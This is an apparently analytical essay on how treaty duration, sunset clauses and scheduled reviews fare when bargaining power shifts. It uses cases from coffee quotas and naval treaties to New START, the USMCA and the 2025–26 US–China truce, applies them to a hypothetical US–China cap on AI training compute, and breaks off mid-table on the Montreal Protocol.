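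Koremenos reports that all three predictions held up well. The 2019 essay calls the results from this dataset "impressive" but gives no figure for the size of the effect. The comparison between economic and environmental agreements suggests a large effect, but it rests on two subjects and two versions of the sample, and trade and pollution agreements differ in many other ways. The sample also contains only agreements that governments concluded, so it can show that agreements made under uncertainty tend to have end dates, but not how many negotiations failed because the parties could not agree on one.

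Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, extended and reanalysed the 2005 data. They suspected that Koremenos had left out an important variable, namely whether the parties already had agreements with each other. They found that states with such a history were more likely to limit an agreement's duration, and less likely to include exit clauses or let third parties settle disputes. The effect of uncertainty also depended on this history, so we cannot assume it would be the same for a new kind of treaty.

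If the pattern holds for AI, two governments with no earlier agreement on the subject would be less inclined to rely on an end date and more inclined to seek an explicit right to leave. This inference is loose because the United States and China have many agreements in other fields, and it is unclear how much a shared history in trade or aviation helps with something as sensitive as training compute.

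Limited terms may also shorten negotiations. According to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with an otherwise short expected life. The explanation is that negotiators fight harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Some of the difference may arise because agreements on simple subjects tend both to have short terms and to be negotiated quickly. Still, saving a year could matter a good deal to governments trying to cap training runs while AI systems are improving quickly.

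### Short agreements in a long relationship

The 2019 essay is a reply to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, which American presidents conclude without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Nyarko took this as a sign that treaties are the more serious commitment. Koremenos objects that he treated every agreement that disappeared from the records as a failure, including those the parties had always meant to end. Among the 76 agreements in her sample that involve the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain subjects and to have an end date.

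Her example is a set of four agreements, concluded between 1957 and 1967, under which the United States sold surplus farm products to Taiwan. The first covered cotton, dairy products, tobacco and tallow. Later ones dropped tobacco or tallow, the total value rose and fell, and the fourth set supply periods and maximum quantities. The two governments kept cooperating through these short agreements, each of which fitted the supply and demand of its time.

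Chip licences could work in much the same way as the Taiwan agreements, with a new schedule of permitted models and quantities every few years. However, those agreements covered surplus farm products, and neither side was giving up anything it might need for its security. Little would have happened if one of them had lapsed for a year, whereas a developer could use a year's lapse in a cap on training compute to complete the training run that the cap was supposed to prevent. A series of short agreements is therefore safer for the supply part of a compute agreement than for the part that limits training.

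### When the parties know who will rise

Koremenos's coders asked whether the gains could shift, but not whether the parties expected them to shift towards a particular state. Her results therefore don't show that governments choose shorter terms when they foresee a power shift, and her explanation would not fit that case very well. Insurance appeals to both parties when either could be unlucky. If both know that one of them will be stronger in five years, a sunset clause mostly benefits that state, which can then demand better terms without having to leave. Meyer offers a different reason for the other state to accept the clause, treating it as a concession that a rising state demands before it will join.

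China's dependence on foreign chips will probably fall, but how fast is unclear. It could take many years, or far fewer if Chinese toolmakers have a breakthrough or a supplier country stops enforcing export controls. In the six-year example, where the rising state's outside option grows by 5 a year, fixed terms last three years. They would last seven and a half years if it grew by 2 a year, and less than two if it grew by 8.

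Koremenos's argument applies to this uncertainty about speed. Both states have some reason not to commit for decades on a guess about Chinese semiconductor output. But a date fixed at signature protects them rather poorly. If chip dependence falls slowly, a three-year sunset makes the leading state renegotiate terms that would have held for several more years, which needlessly puts the cap at risk. If dependence falls quickly, the rising state may have left before the sunset date.

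### What governments do before the next talks

Talks take up negotiators' time, and governments that expect them may also change their behaviour beforehand. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes this problem for climate agreements. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will expect it to cut more. A country that foresees this will invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem.

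For example, two countries negotiate a joint limit on emissions and, as in Harstad's model, divide the permits so that both can use the same amount of energy, however much clean energy each has. Before the talks, country A could build wind farms that supply two extra units of energy, each worth 4, at a cost of 6. Together the countries would gain 8 − 6 = 2. But if A builds them, the countries will then agree to move one permit from A to B, leaving A with only one extra unit. A would pay 6 to gain 4, so it doesn't build. If the permits were already fixed for the whole life of the wind farms, A would keep both units and would build.

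Harstad shows that countries can invest less in clean technology before a short-term agreement than they would with no agreement, because they expect the agreement to ease the climate problem and so see their own investment as less urgent. The loss can outweigh the benefit of lower emissions, leaving everyone worse off than with no agreements. This is more likely when clean technology is expensive and long-lasting and when many countries take part. The countries cannot easily avoid this outcome, because once the time for investing has passed, they all gain from negotiating.

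He recommends longer terms, with caps that tighten toward the end, because the prospect of new talks again discourages investment, but nobody knows what the caps should be several decades from now. His evidence is mostly theoretical, and he admits that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement are too few cases to learn much from. He cites a 2008 press report that countries seeking concessions in climate talks complained that places like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

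Chip factories strengthen a country's bargaining position by making it easier to leave an agreement, whereas wind farms weaken it by letting the country concede more. A rising state that expects talks in three years therefore has a reason to overinvest in factories beforehand. The leading state has a similar reason to spend money on holding it back, for instance by paying other suppliers to tighten their export controls.

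Suppose an agreement is worth 100 a year to two states together, and each would get 35 a year without it (its outside option). At the review, they will split the gain from cooperating equally for the next three years, so each would get 50 a year, or 150 in total. The rising state can spend 12 on factories that raise its outside option by 10 a year. It doesn't need the factories while the agreement supplies it with chips, but having them would raise its share at the review by 5 a year. The leading state can spend 12 on measures that lower the rising state's outside option by 10 a year, which would raise the leading state's share by 5 a year. The table gives each state's total over three years, with the rising state's first.

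| | Leading state does not spend | Leading state spends |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state does not spend | 150, 150 | 135, 153 |
| Rising state spends | 153, 135 | 138, 138 |

Each state does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend, the split stays the same, and each ends up 12 worse off. Each review repeats this contest. Longer terms make reviews less frequent, but winning each one is worth more because the winner keeps its better terms for longer.

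The states could avoid this by deciding at signature how the division will change, for example by giving the rising state 35 a year until year 3 and 50 afterwards, regardless of what either has built. Neither could then win a better share by spending before year 3. But the schedule would rely on a forecast of how fast the rising state will grow, and the less accurate the forecast, the sooner one of them will want to reopen the schedule. It would also remove only part of China's incentive to build chip factories, because China's reasons for building them go well beyond bargaining over an AI agreement.

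Harstad also gives a reason why a short first term might be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. When few countries have joined a climate agreement, its members may prefer a short one, hoping that others will join the next. Short agreements bring back the hold-up problem, which makes staying outside less attractive, so more countries may end up taking part. If the United States and China began a compute agreement, they might want other states with large data centres or important chip suppliers to join later, and a short first term would make it easier to redesign the agreement for them.

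### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases. It entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five more. In 2020 the Trump administration first wanted China to take part in any new deal and then asked Russia for a freeze on all warheads. The two sides had not agreed when Joe Biden took office in January 2021, about two weeks before the treaty was due to expire. He and Vladimir Putin extended it for the full five years with two days left.

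Inspections under New START stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, and said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Trump turned down Putin's offer and said that experts should work on a new and better treaty.

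The end date did not cause most of this. Inspections had stopped almost six years before the treaty expired, and Russia's suspension grew out of the war in Ukraine. The sunset clause mattered more at the end, when the numerical limits, the one part Russia said it still respected, lapsed without either government having to renounce them. Under an indefinite treaty, a president who wanted to withdraw would have had to give formal notice and explain why. That would not have stopped a determined president, but it would have made ending the limits politically harder.

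The previous treaty, START, expired in December 2009 while the two governments were still negotiating its replacement, and American inspectors had no access to Russian nuclear bases until New START took effect 14 months later. The gap did little lasting harm because both governments wanted a new treaty. The same kind of clause had very different results depending on the state of relations when the treaty expired, which the drafters could not have known in advance.

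The power shift that mattered most to the United States also took place outside the treaty. China's nuclear arsenal more than doubled while New START was in force, and American officials became reluctant to accept limits that did not apply to China. China declined to join because its arsenal was still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A sunset clause gives two parties an opportunity to respond to a third state's rise, but it cannot make that state negotiate. In a compute agreement between the United States and China, the third state might have built its own large data centres or might rent computing power to anyone who can pay.

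A 14-month gap in inspections would probably harm a compute agreement more than a missile treaty. Satellites can count missile silos, which stay in place, but chips fit in a lorry. If inspectors leave a monitored facility for a year, it may be impossible to establish afterwards where its chips went. Negotiators who want a sunset clause on the cap could therefore add a survival clause that keeps inspections going after the cap expires, so that the two states do not have to recount chips from scratch if they later agree on a new cap.

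### The dated limits in the Iran nuclear deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on its uranium programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits ended on different dates. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent.

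| Limit | Length | Would have ended in about |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 10 years | 2026 |
| Enrichment to at most 3.67 per cent | 15 years | 2031 |
| At most 300 kg of enriched uranium | 15 years | 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | 2041 |

Critics said that these dates let Iran gain by waiting. It could comply, sell its oil, continue some research on better centrifuges and end up with an unrestricted programme and a stronger economy. The deal had lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. But even Barack Obama, whose government had negotiated the deal, conceded in April 2015 that this time might shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15.

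Defenders replied that Iran would almost certainly have refused permanent limits, so the choice was between 15 years of restrictions and none. Some obligations had no end date, including Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons and its duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other governments would also have had more than a decade to negotiate a follow-on agreement. This is the weakest argument, because the deal did not oblige Iran to negotiate one, and Iran would have had less reason to do so as the limits neared expiry.

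The deal broke down long before the main dates arrived, so events did not settle the argument. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He named the sunset provisions among his reasons, along with Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The deal would have capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent until about 2031. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

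So nobody knows whether Iran would have waited for the limits to expire and then raced ahead. The United States, which expected its position to weaken, left first. This fits the earlier argument that a leading state has most reason to pull out of an agreement in its early years. It also complicates Meyer's account of sunset clauses as a concession, because the expiry dates helped bring Iran into the deal but also gave the deal's American opponents a reason to leave. A different president might well have stayed, so the dates can't be the whole explanation.

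Part of the trouble was that the two sides' obligations did not end together. The limits on Iran's nuclear program were due to expire over time, while Iran kept its sanctions relief and was due to receive more. A compute agreement would invite the same complaint if the cap on training expired in 2032 but the leading state still had to supply chips. If both obligations ended on the same day, the rising state would lose something by letting the agreement lapse, at least while it still needed the chips.

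An end date can also prompt a party to use a right before losing it. The European members of the Iran nuclear deal could restore United Nations sanctions through a procedure called snapback, which was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They had complained of Iranian violations for years without using it. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, with Russian and Chinese support, rejected the move as unlawful. If a compute agreement let the leading state cut off chips for a violation, but only until a certain date, that state would be most likely to do so in the months before the date, and the rising state would have reason to stockpile chips in advance.

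## Scheduled renegotiation when the balance has changed

Many agreements with an end date also commit the parties to discuss what should follow. In the five cases below, that discussion came after a party's bargaining position had changed. Coffee exporters used it to agree new terms, Japan left a naval treaty, and the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made that treaty permanent. The other two cases, a North American trade agreement and the truce between the United States and China, were still unsettled in early December 2026.

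### The International Coffee Agreements

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set an export quota for each producing country to raise and steady coffee prices. Importing countries helped enforce the quotas, so an exporter could not easily sell more than its share in the main markets. Quota shares also determined the exporters' votes. The agreement lasted about five years.

The balance among exporters was already shifting when they signed. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries were expanding production fast and finding more buyers. Koremenos argues that the exporters could not have agreed on shares without a limited duration. The limit meant that African producers had to accept small quotas for only a few years, and Brazil could expect its rivals to comply for that long.

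Koremenos developed the idea in an earlier paper, *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002). In her other models, shocks change how much an agreement is worth to each party. Here she considers shocks to the parties' relative bargaining power, and argues that states can keep cooperating through them, even unpredictable ones, if they choose the agreement's duration and renegotiation provisions carefully.

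A rough calculation shows why a growing producer would stay for one term. *Market Power in International Commodity Trade* (Igami, 2015) estimates that the agreement raised the price of coffee 75 per cent above its level under competition among exporters, which moved about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. Suppose the competitive price is 1, and a group of African countries has a quota of 40 units and can at first produce exactly 40, but its capacity grows by 5 units a year. Inside the agreement, the group earns 40 × 1.75 = 70 a year. If it left and the agreement collapsed, it would earn 40 in the first year and 45 in the next, and would not reach 70 until six years after signing. A five-year term therefore keeps the group in throughout, but a twenty-year term with the same quotas would not. The group would stay longer if we counted the cost of growing the extra coffee.

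The members reset the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in the 1983 one, an average of less than 3 percentage points per reset over two decades. This fits Powell's argument that a gradual shift in power leaves room for a concession each time. Brazil kept agreeing even though each reset also moved votes to the rising producers, which strengthened them for the next round.

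If the talks failed, the quotas lapsed, as they did in 1972 when exporters and importers could not agree on quotas and prices. The organisation carried on as a place to meet and collect statistics, and quotas came back in 1980 under the 1976 agreement. They collapsed again in July 1989, this time permanently. Igami attributes four-fifths of the price fall that followed to this second collapse.

Economists and political scientists disagree about whether the collapse of the coffee quotas in 1989 was a failure. Pichop and Kemegue (2006), in *International Coffee Agreement*, find that the agreement adjusted to changes in its environment but ultimately failed because some countries never joined and the members wanted different things. Koremenos thinks it ended because it had served its purpose. The United States, the largest importer, had paid higher prices because it feared unstable coffee revenue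 would ruin Latin American economies and push them towards the Soviet side. She says this reason disappeared once prices had steadied, those economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. The timing doesn't quite fit her account, since the quotas collapsed some months before the Berlin Wall fell, but the Soviet threat was already receding.

On either account, the agreement failed once the state paying for the gains lost interest, even though the exporters had succeeded in dividing them. A compute agreement would have the same weakness if the leading state supplied chips in return for something it later stopped valuing.

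### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and other large warships. Article IV allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's delegates had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60. Japan did win a promise, in Article XIX, that Britain and the United States would build no new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

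Two articles dealt with change:

- Under Article XXI, a party that thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call a conference, and the parties could then amend the treaty by mutual agreement. The article also provided for a conference on technical and scientific developments as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. Since the treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, that conference was due after August 1931.
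- Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936, and after that until two years after any party gave notice. To end it on the 1936 date, a party had to give notice two years before. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet in conference within a year of it.

Accounts that describe the treaty as expiring in 1936 are therefore a little misleading, because it would have continued if nobody had given notice.

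Japan's bargaining position improved in one respect. By the early 1930s it had built nearly all the ships the limits allowed, while the United States had built far fewer than its limits allowed, so the gap between the fleets was narrower than the 60 to 100 ratio. Japanese politics changed more than its bargaining position did. Officers who had opposed the ratio from the start gained influence in the navy, the army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations.

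The powers met in London in 1930, before the eight-year conference fell due. The United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan won the right to about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and to equality in submarines, but stayed at 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The new treaty was also to end on 31 December 1936, with another conference in 1935. At home, the Japanese naval staff accused the government of overriding it. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November, and he died of his wounds the next year. The parties had already renegotiated and made a real concession to the dissatisfied state, and the concession made its government more vulnerable to the people who wanted to leave the treaties.

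In preliminary talks in 1934, Japan demanded the same limit on total tonnage as Britain and the United States, and they refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice to end the treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out in January. The other powers agreed on some limits on the size of ships and guns, but the ratios ended on 31 December 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato*, which at over 60,000 tons far exceeded the treaty's limit of 35,000.

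If a conference under Article XXI failed, the old ratios continued, but if one failed after a party had given notice under Article XXIII, no party would be bound by ratios. Japan gave notice before the conference, so its exit was already secured and it could get parity by waiting.

Japan probably did not leave because it had outgrown the terms. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation in 1922, had accepted the ratio because Japan could not afford an arms race with the United States. It still could not in 1934, when the American economy was several times larger than its own. In 1940 a single act of Congress authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70 per cent. Measured in ships, Japan's outside option was worse than the treaty. Its leaders either misjudged this or cared more about equal status and freedom to act in China. A renegotiation clause that tied the ratio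 to industrial strength would not have satisfied them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons, forbids other members from acquiring them, and commits the five to negotiate towards disarmament. The two superpowers' draft had no end date. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, by the political scientist Michal Onderco, American officials thought a review conference after five years would satisfy governments that disliked an unlimited commitment.

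A German official feared that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep German industry from keeping up with modern technology. Switzerland thought an indefinite commitment hardly conceivable in a field that changed so fast, and Italy's delegate compared it to an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed fixed terms that would renew automatically, with a right to leave on six months' notice, but the Soviet Union refused to make exit so easy. Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. One historian of the talks suggests that the drafters chose 25 years because the nuclear age was about that old. The same reasoning would lead to a much shorter term for frontier AI.

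By 1995 the states that had asked for the end date no longer wanted it. The United States had given its allies conventional military help and nuclear protection, several European governments had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Opposition to a permanent treaty now came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm.

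Article X.2 required a conference 25 years after the treaty's entry into force to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority of the parties would decide for everyone, and no state had to ratify the result. Critics who wanted to keep pressure on the nuclear powers proposed three alternatives to permanence:

- Under a green-light rolling extension, the treaty would run for a series of fixed periods, and the parties would have to vote to begin each new one.
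- Under a red-light rolling extension, the next period would begin automatically unless the parties voted to stop it.
- Under a conditional extension, the treaty's future would depend on progress on disarmament.

A green light gives the most power to a state that wants concessions, because the state can withhold its vote to continue the treaty. A red light gives it less power, because it must assemble a majority to end the treaty. Drafters of a compute agreement would face the same choice about each new term.

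The conference met in New York in April and May 1995, and more than a hundred states backed a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. On 11 May the parties adopted the extension without a vote, after the conference president had established that a majority supported it. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, as part of the same package. The goals included a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and talks on banning the production of nuclear material for weapons have made no progress.

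The article offered only different kinds of extension and did not provide for the case in which no option won a majority. This may have helped the supporters of permanence, because opponents could not count on the treaty lapsing. The decision to make the treaty permanent also removed the deadline that gave the non-nuclear states their leverage. They had a strong bargaining position only once, in 1995, and the nuclear powers could later neglect some of the promises they made then.

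Choi (2021), in *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, gives a less flattering reason for the treaty's durability. He argues that security institutions survive a large power shift best when they contain few great powers and their rules mainly constrain minor ones. A great power that has gained strength will demand new rules and break the old ones if it does not get them. The NPT survived because it mostly restrains weaker states, and NATO because it has only one great power. The Concert of Europe, an arrangement among the great powers after 1815, bound them all and broke down with the Crimean War. Choi built the argument on those three cases, but Japan's exit in the 1930s also fits it. A compute agreement between the United States and China would bind two great powers, so on Choi's account it would be less likely to survive a power shift.

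### The USMCA review of July 2026

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), which Trump's first administration negotiated, took effect on 1 July 2020 with a 16-year term. In the sixth year the three governments had to hold a joint review and state whether they wanted to extend the agreement for another 16 years. According to Mondaq's *Canada Trade*, American law required the US Trade Representative to invite public comments at least 270 days before the review and report to Congress at least 180 days before it.

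Since 2020 the American government had changed its view of the agreement and become more willing to use tariffs against its neighbours, though the three economies still ranked in the same order by size. Canada and Mexico wanted to renew, but on 1 July 2026 the United States refused to do so on the existing terms, complaining of shortcomings in the agreement and of American trade deficits with both countries.

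Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) explains that after a refusal the agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year at which the parties can still agree to extend it. Any of them can also withdraw on six months' notice. Unanimous consent in July would have given the three countries 16 years before expiry. Without it they had ten, and the number falls each year. Refusing to extend therefore carries little risk at first and more as expiry approaches. The clause also places the first difficult negotiation ten years before the expiry date, which New START's drafters did not do.

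As the agreement's remaining term shrinks, each year of uncertainty probably hurts Mexico and Canada more than the United States, because they depend more on the American market than it does on theirs. Firms may put off investment while the future is uncertain, and Legal 500 suggests that the United States could use the annual reviews to press for concessions on issues such as digital trade. The clause has given the strongest party a recurring chance to bargain without requiring anything from it in return.

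The United States also changed the bargain outside the review. On 20 July, Trump announced 50 per cent tariffs on certain Canadian goods, to begin on 19 August. They apply even to goods that would otherwise enter duty-free under the USMCA, according to Mondaq. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, wants a separate deal to remove American tariffs on cars, steel and aluminium. She insisted on 4 December that it would not replace the three-country treaty, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico Tariff Deal Won't Replace Trade Pact* (2026). The US Trade Representative has already begun consulting the public for the 2027 review, as Schwesig and Scharf (2026) note in *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review*. So far the scheduled review has produced neither new terms nor an exit, and the treaty remains in force, but its practical value depends increasingly on decisions made outside the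 review.

### The US–China truce

Trump and Xi's October 2025 truce in Busan is the closest of the five to a compute agreement, because part of it exchanged relief from technology controls for access to materials. The United States had just adopted its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own by 50 per cent or more. China had just tightened its controls on rare earths, metals that car makers and arms manufacturers need. The United States agreed to suspend its rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The two sides also held back some tariffs, and China promised to buy American soybeans and other farm products. Most of the suspensions ran for a year, until about 10 November 2026.

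Both sides' leverage changed during that year. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump had used in 2025, and his administration began rebuilding them under other laws. China had meanwhile shown that its control of rare-earth refining could halt factories abroad, as The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* recounts. The United States approached the expiry date with a weaker legal basis for its main threat, though a government can work around a court decision faster than a mineral shortage.

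The truce had no renegotiation clause. It worked through separate domestic measures, each with its own end date, after which the suspended restrictions would return. The Affiliates Rule would have come back on 10 November without any new decision. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the government had not repealed or changed the rule.

On 23 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and announced an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Bessent said they had discussed whether they could reach a bigger deal instead of a series of smaller ones, and that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The extension took weeks to become law. The US government filed the extension of its suspension on 5 November, four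 days before the old one ran out, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China announced most of its own extensions on 9 November, including the continued suspension of a 24 per cent tariff and waivers for certain minerals, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026).

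On 24 November, China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, to the United States. The suspension was due to end three days later and now runs to 27 January, 17 days after the rest of the truce expires, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If the truce lapses on 10 January, China will briefly still be allowing exports it could threaten to cut off, unless it changes the date.

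Both governments kept adding pressure while the truce held. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the tighter American rules on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November and also require licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American-owned customers. These rules did not obviously break the truce, which covered the Affiliates Rule but no other chip controls. On 25 November the administration proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, which it says stays within the truce, and warned that the rate could rise to 40 per cent. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said Washington was using the threat to secure mineral shipments and farm purchases, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. Dan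 Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said such measures had become a pattern before every major summit, according to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs*.

This resembles the contest described in the last section, in which each side spends money before a review to improve its position. A tariff threat costs little to make, but after a two-month extension the next contest starts almost at once. Both governments still extended when the first deadline came, because the default outcome would have hurt both quickly. American factories would have had to worry about mineral supplies and Chinese firms about a much wider blacklist, so neither government could treat failure as a win.

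### What separates a reset from an exit

The cases differ most clearly in how much the dissatisfied state stood to lose if the talks failed.

| Agreement | Who wanted change | If the talks failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 1968 to 1983 | African and other growing exporters | Quotas lapse and the price falls for every exporter | New shares three times, with a gap in the 1970s |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1934–36 | Japan | No ratios for anyone, since Japan had given notice | Exit |
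| NPT, 1995 | Non-aligned states | Not stated, though the text offered only extension | Permanent extension in return for promises |
| USMCA, 2026 | The United States | Agreement continues to 2036 with annual reviews | No new terms yet |
| US–China truce, 2026 | Both sides | Suspended controls and tariffs return | Two-month extension |

An African coffee exporter that refused every offer would have sold more coffee at a much lower price. Japan's leaders thought they would be better off without the ratios, so nothing short of parity could keep them in. The rule that a state leaves when it prefers leaving to the best available offer is close to a truism. Negotiators need signs they can see years in advance, and the cases suggest a few.

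One is whether the parties can meet the demand in small steps. Coffee exporters could shift quotas by two or three points, and the loser could accept it. Japan's demand could partly be met this way in 1930, when it gained ten points in some classes of ship. By 1934 it wanted equality, and a state that wants equality for its own sake is unlikely to be satisfied with 80 per cent. China might react in the same way to a compute agreement that gave it a lower cap than the United States. It would be safer to give both states the same cap at signature and keep the things they expect to renegotiate, such as chip allocations and licence prices, in a form they can change a little at a time. Equal caps would still leave one side ahead if it had better algorithms or a larger stock of chips, but the inequality would not be written into the treaty.

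The timing of talks also matters. The naval treaty's final conference followed the notice of termination, whereas the coffee exporters negotiated while the old quotas were still in force and their expiry threatened everyone. The USMCA's first review comes ten years before expiry, which protects the agreement from a bad year but gives the parties no urgent reason to settle. A compute agreement might combine protection with urgency by opening talks a year or two before the terms end and barring notice of withdrawal until the talks are over. A determined state could still give notice, but it would be openly breaking the agreement.

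In both recent cases, the United States changed what the agreement was worth to its partners without amending its text, through tariffs in one case and new chip controls in the other. If a review clause covers the cap and the inspections but not export controls, the leading state can alter the bargain the day after each review. The rising state could do the same by restricting its mineral exports if the agreement did not cover them. The parties could list the controls that neither may tighten between reviews, although governments that see export controls as a national security matter will resist.

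These inferences rest on five well-known or recent cases, not a random sample, and there are at least as many plausible explanations as cases. The coffee agreement differs from the naval treaty in its default outcome, but also in its subject, number of members, speed of the shift and decade. Two of the five cases are unfinished. The truce is the only one between just two states, and it is not a treaty. If, as Meyer argues, rising states demand limited terms before they join, many agreements with review dates will be ones in which the parties already expected trouble, so a high rate of exit among them would not prove that the dates cause exit.

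We also cannot observe what Japan would have done under a treaty with no end date. It might have stayed longer, because leaving would have meant an open breach. But that did not stop Germany in 1935, when Hitler announced conscription in plain violation of the Treaty of Versailles, whose limits on the German army had no end date.

The cases are better at disproving strong claims than at supporting a general rule. A scheduled review does not always end in a break-up, since the coffee exporters reset their shares three times while power moved from one group to another. But Japan left despite having a regular chance to renegotiate. To learn how often each happens, a researcher could take a random sample like Koremenos's 234 treaties, pick out those with a scheduled review, and record who had gained strength by the time of the review, what applied if the talks failed and whether anyone left.

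## Adjustment procedures and the Montreal Protocol

The best-known adjustment procedure is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The treaty first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

The signatories agreed to halve their consumption of CFCs over about ten years. Within five years the developed countries had decided to end almost all consumption by 1996, because the evidence of damage had grown and chemical companies had found substitutes faster than many people expected. They did not have to ratify the treaty again to change the dates. The number in a cap on training compute would also go out of date, probably much faster.

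### Article 2(9) step by step

The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), contains the procedure in Article 2(9):

1. The parties assess the limits at least every four years, as Article 6 requires, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Panels of experts report to them first.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
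3. The parties must make every effort to agree by consensus.
4. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort. A proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party of the decision. It takes effect six months later unless the parties have chosen another date.
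6. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it.

The vote in step 4 protects both groups. Representatives of 144 parties attended the 2018 meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018). If all 144 parties had voted, a proposal would have needed 96 votes overall. Suppose 100 of them were developing countries. If all 100 and exactly half of the other 44 had supported the proposal, it would have had 122 votes but still failed because it lacked a majority of the second group.

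Adjustments can change how much of a listed chemical the parties may produce or consume, and by when. They can also change a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the number by which the treaty multiplies its tonnage before adding chemicals together. For example, 100 tonnes of CFC-11 (potential 1.0) and 100 tonnes of CFC-115 (0.6) count as 160. In 1995 the parties lowered the potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

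The parties need an amendment to add a new chemical to the list; they cannot do it by adjustment. They can later adjust a limit that an amendment introduced, but neither the limit nor the adjustment applies to a state that never ratified the amendment.

### The record since 1990

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings. The dates in the table apply to developed countries unless otherwise noted. HCFCs are less harmful substitutes for CFCs, and methyl chloroform is a solvent.

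| Meeting | Main changes | Months from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|
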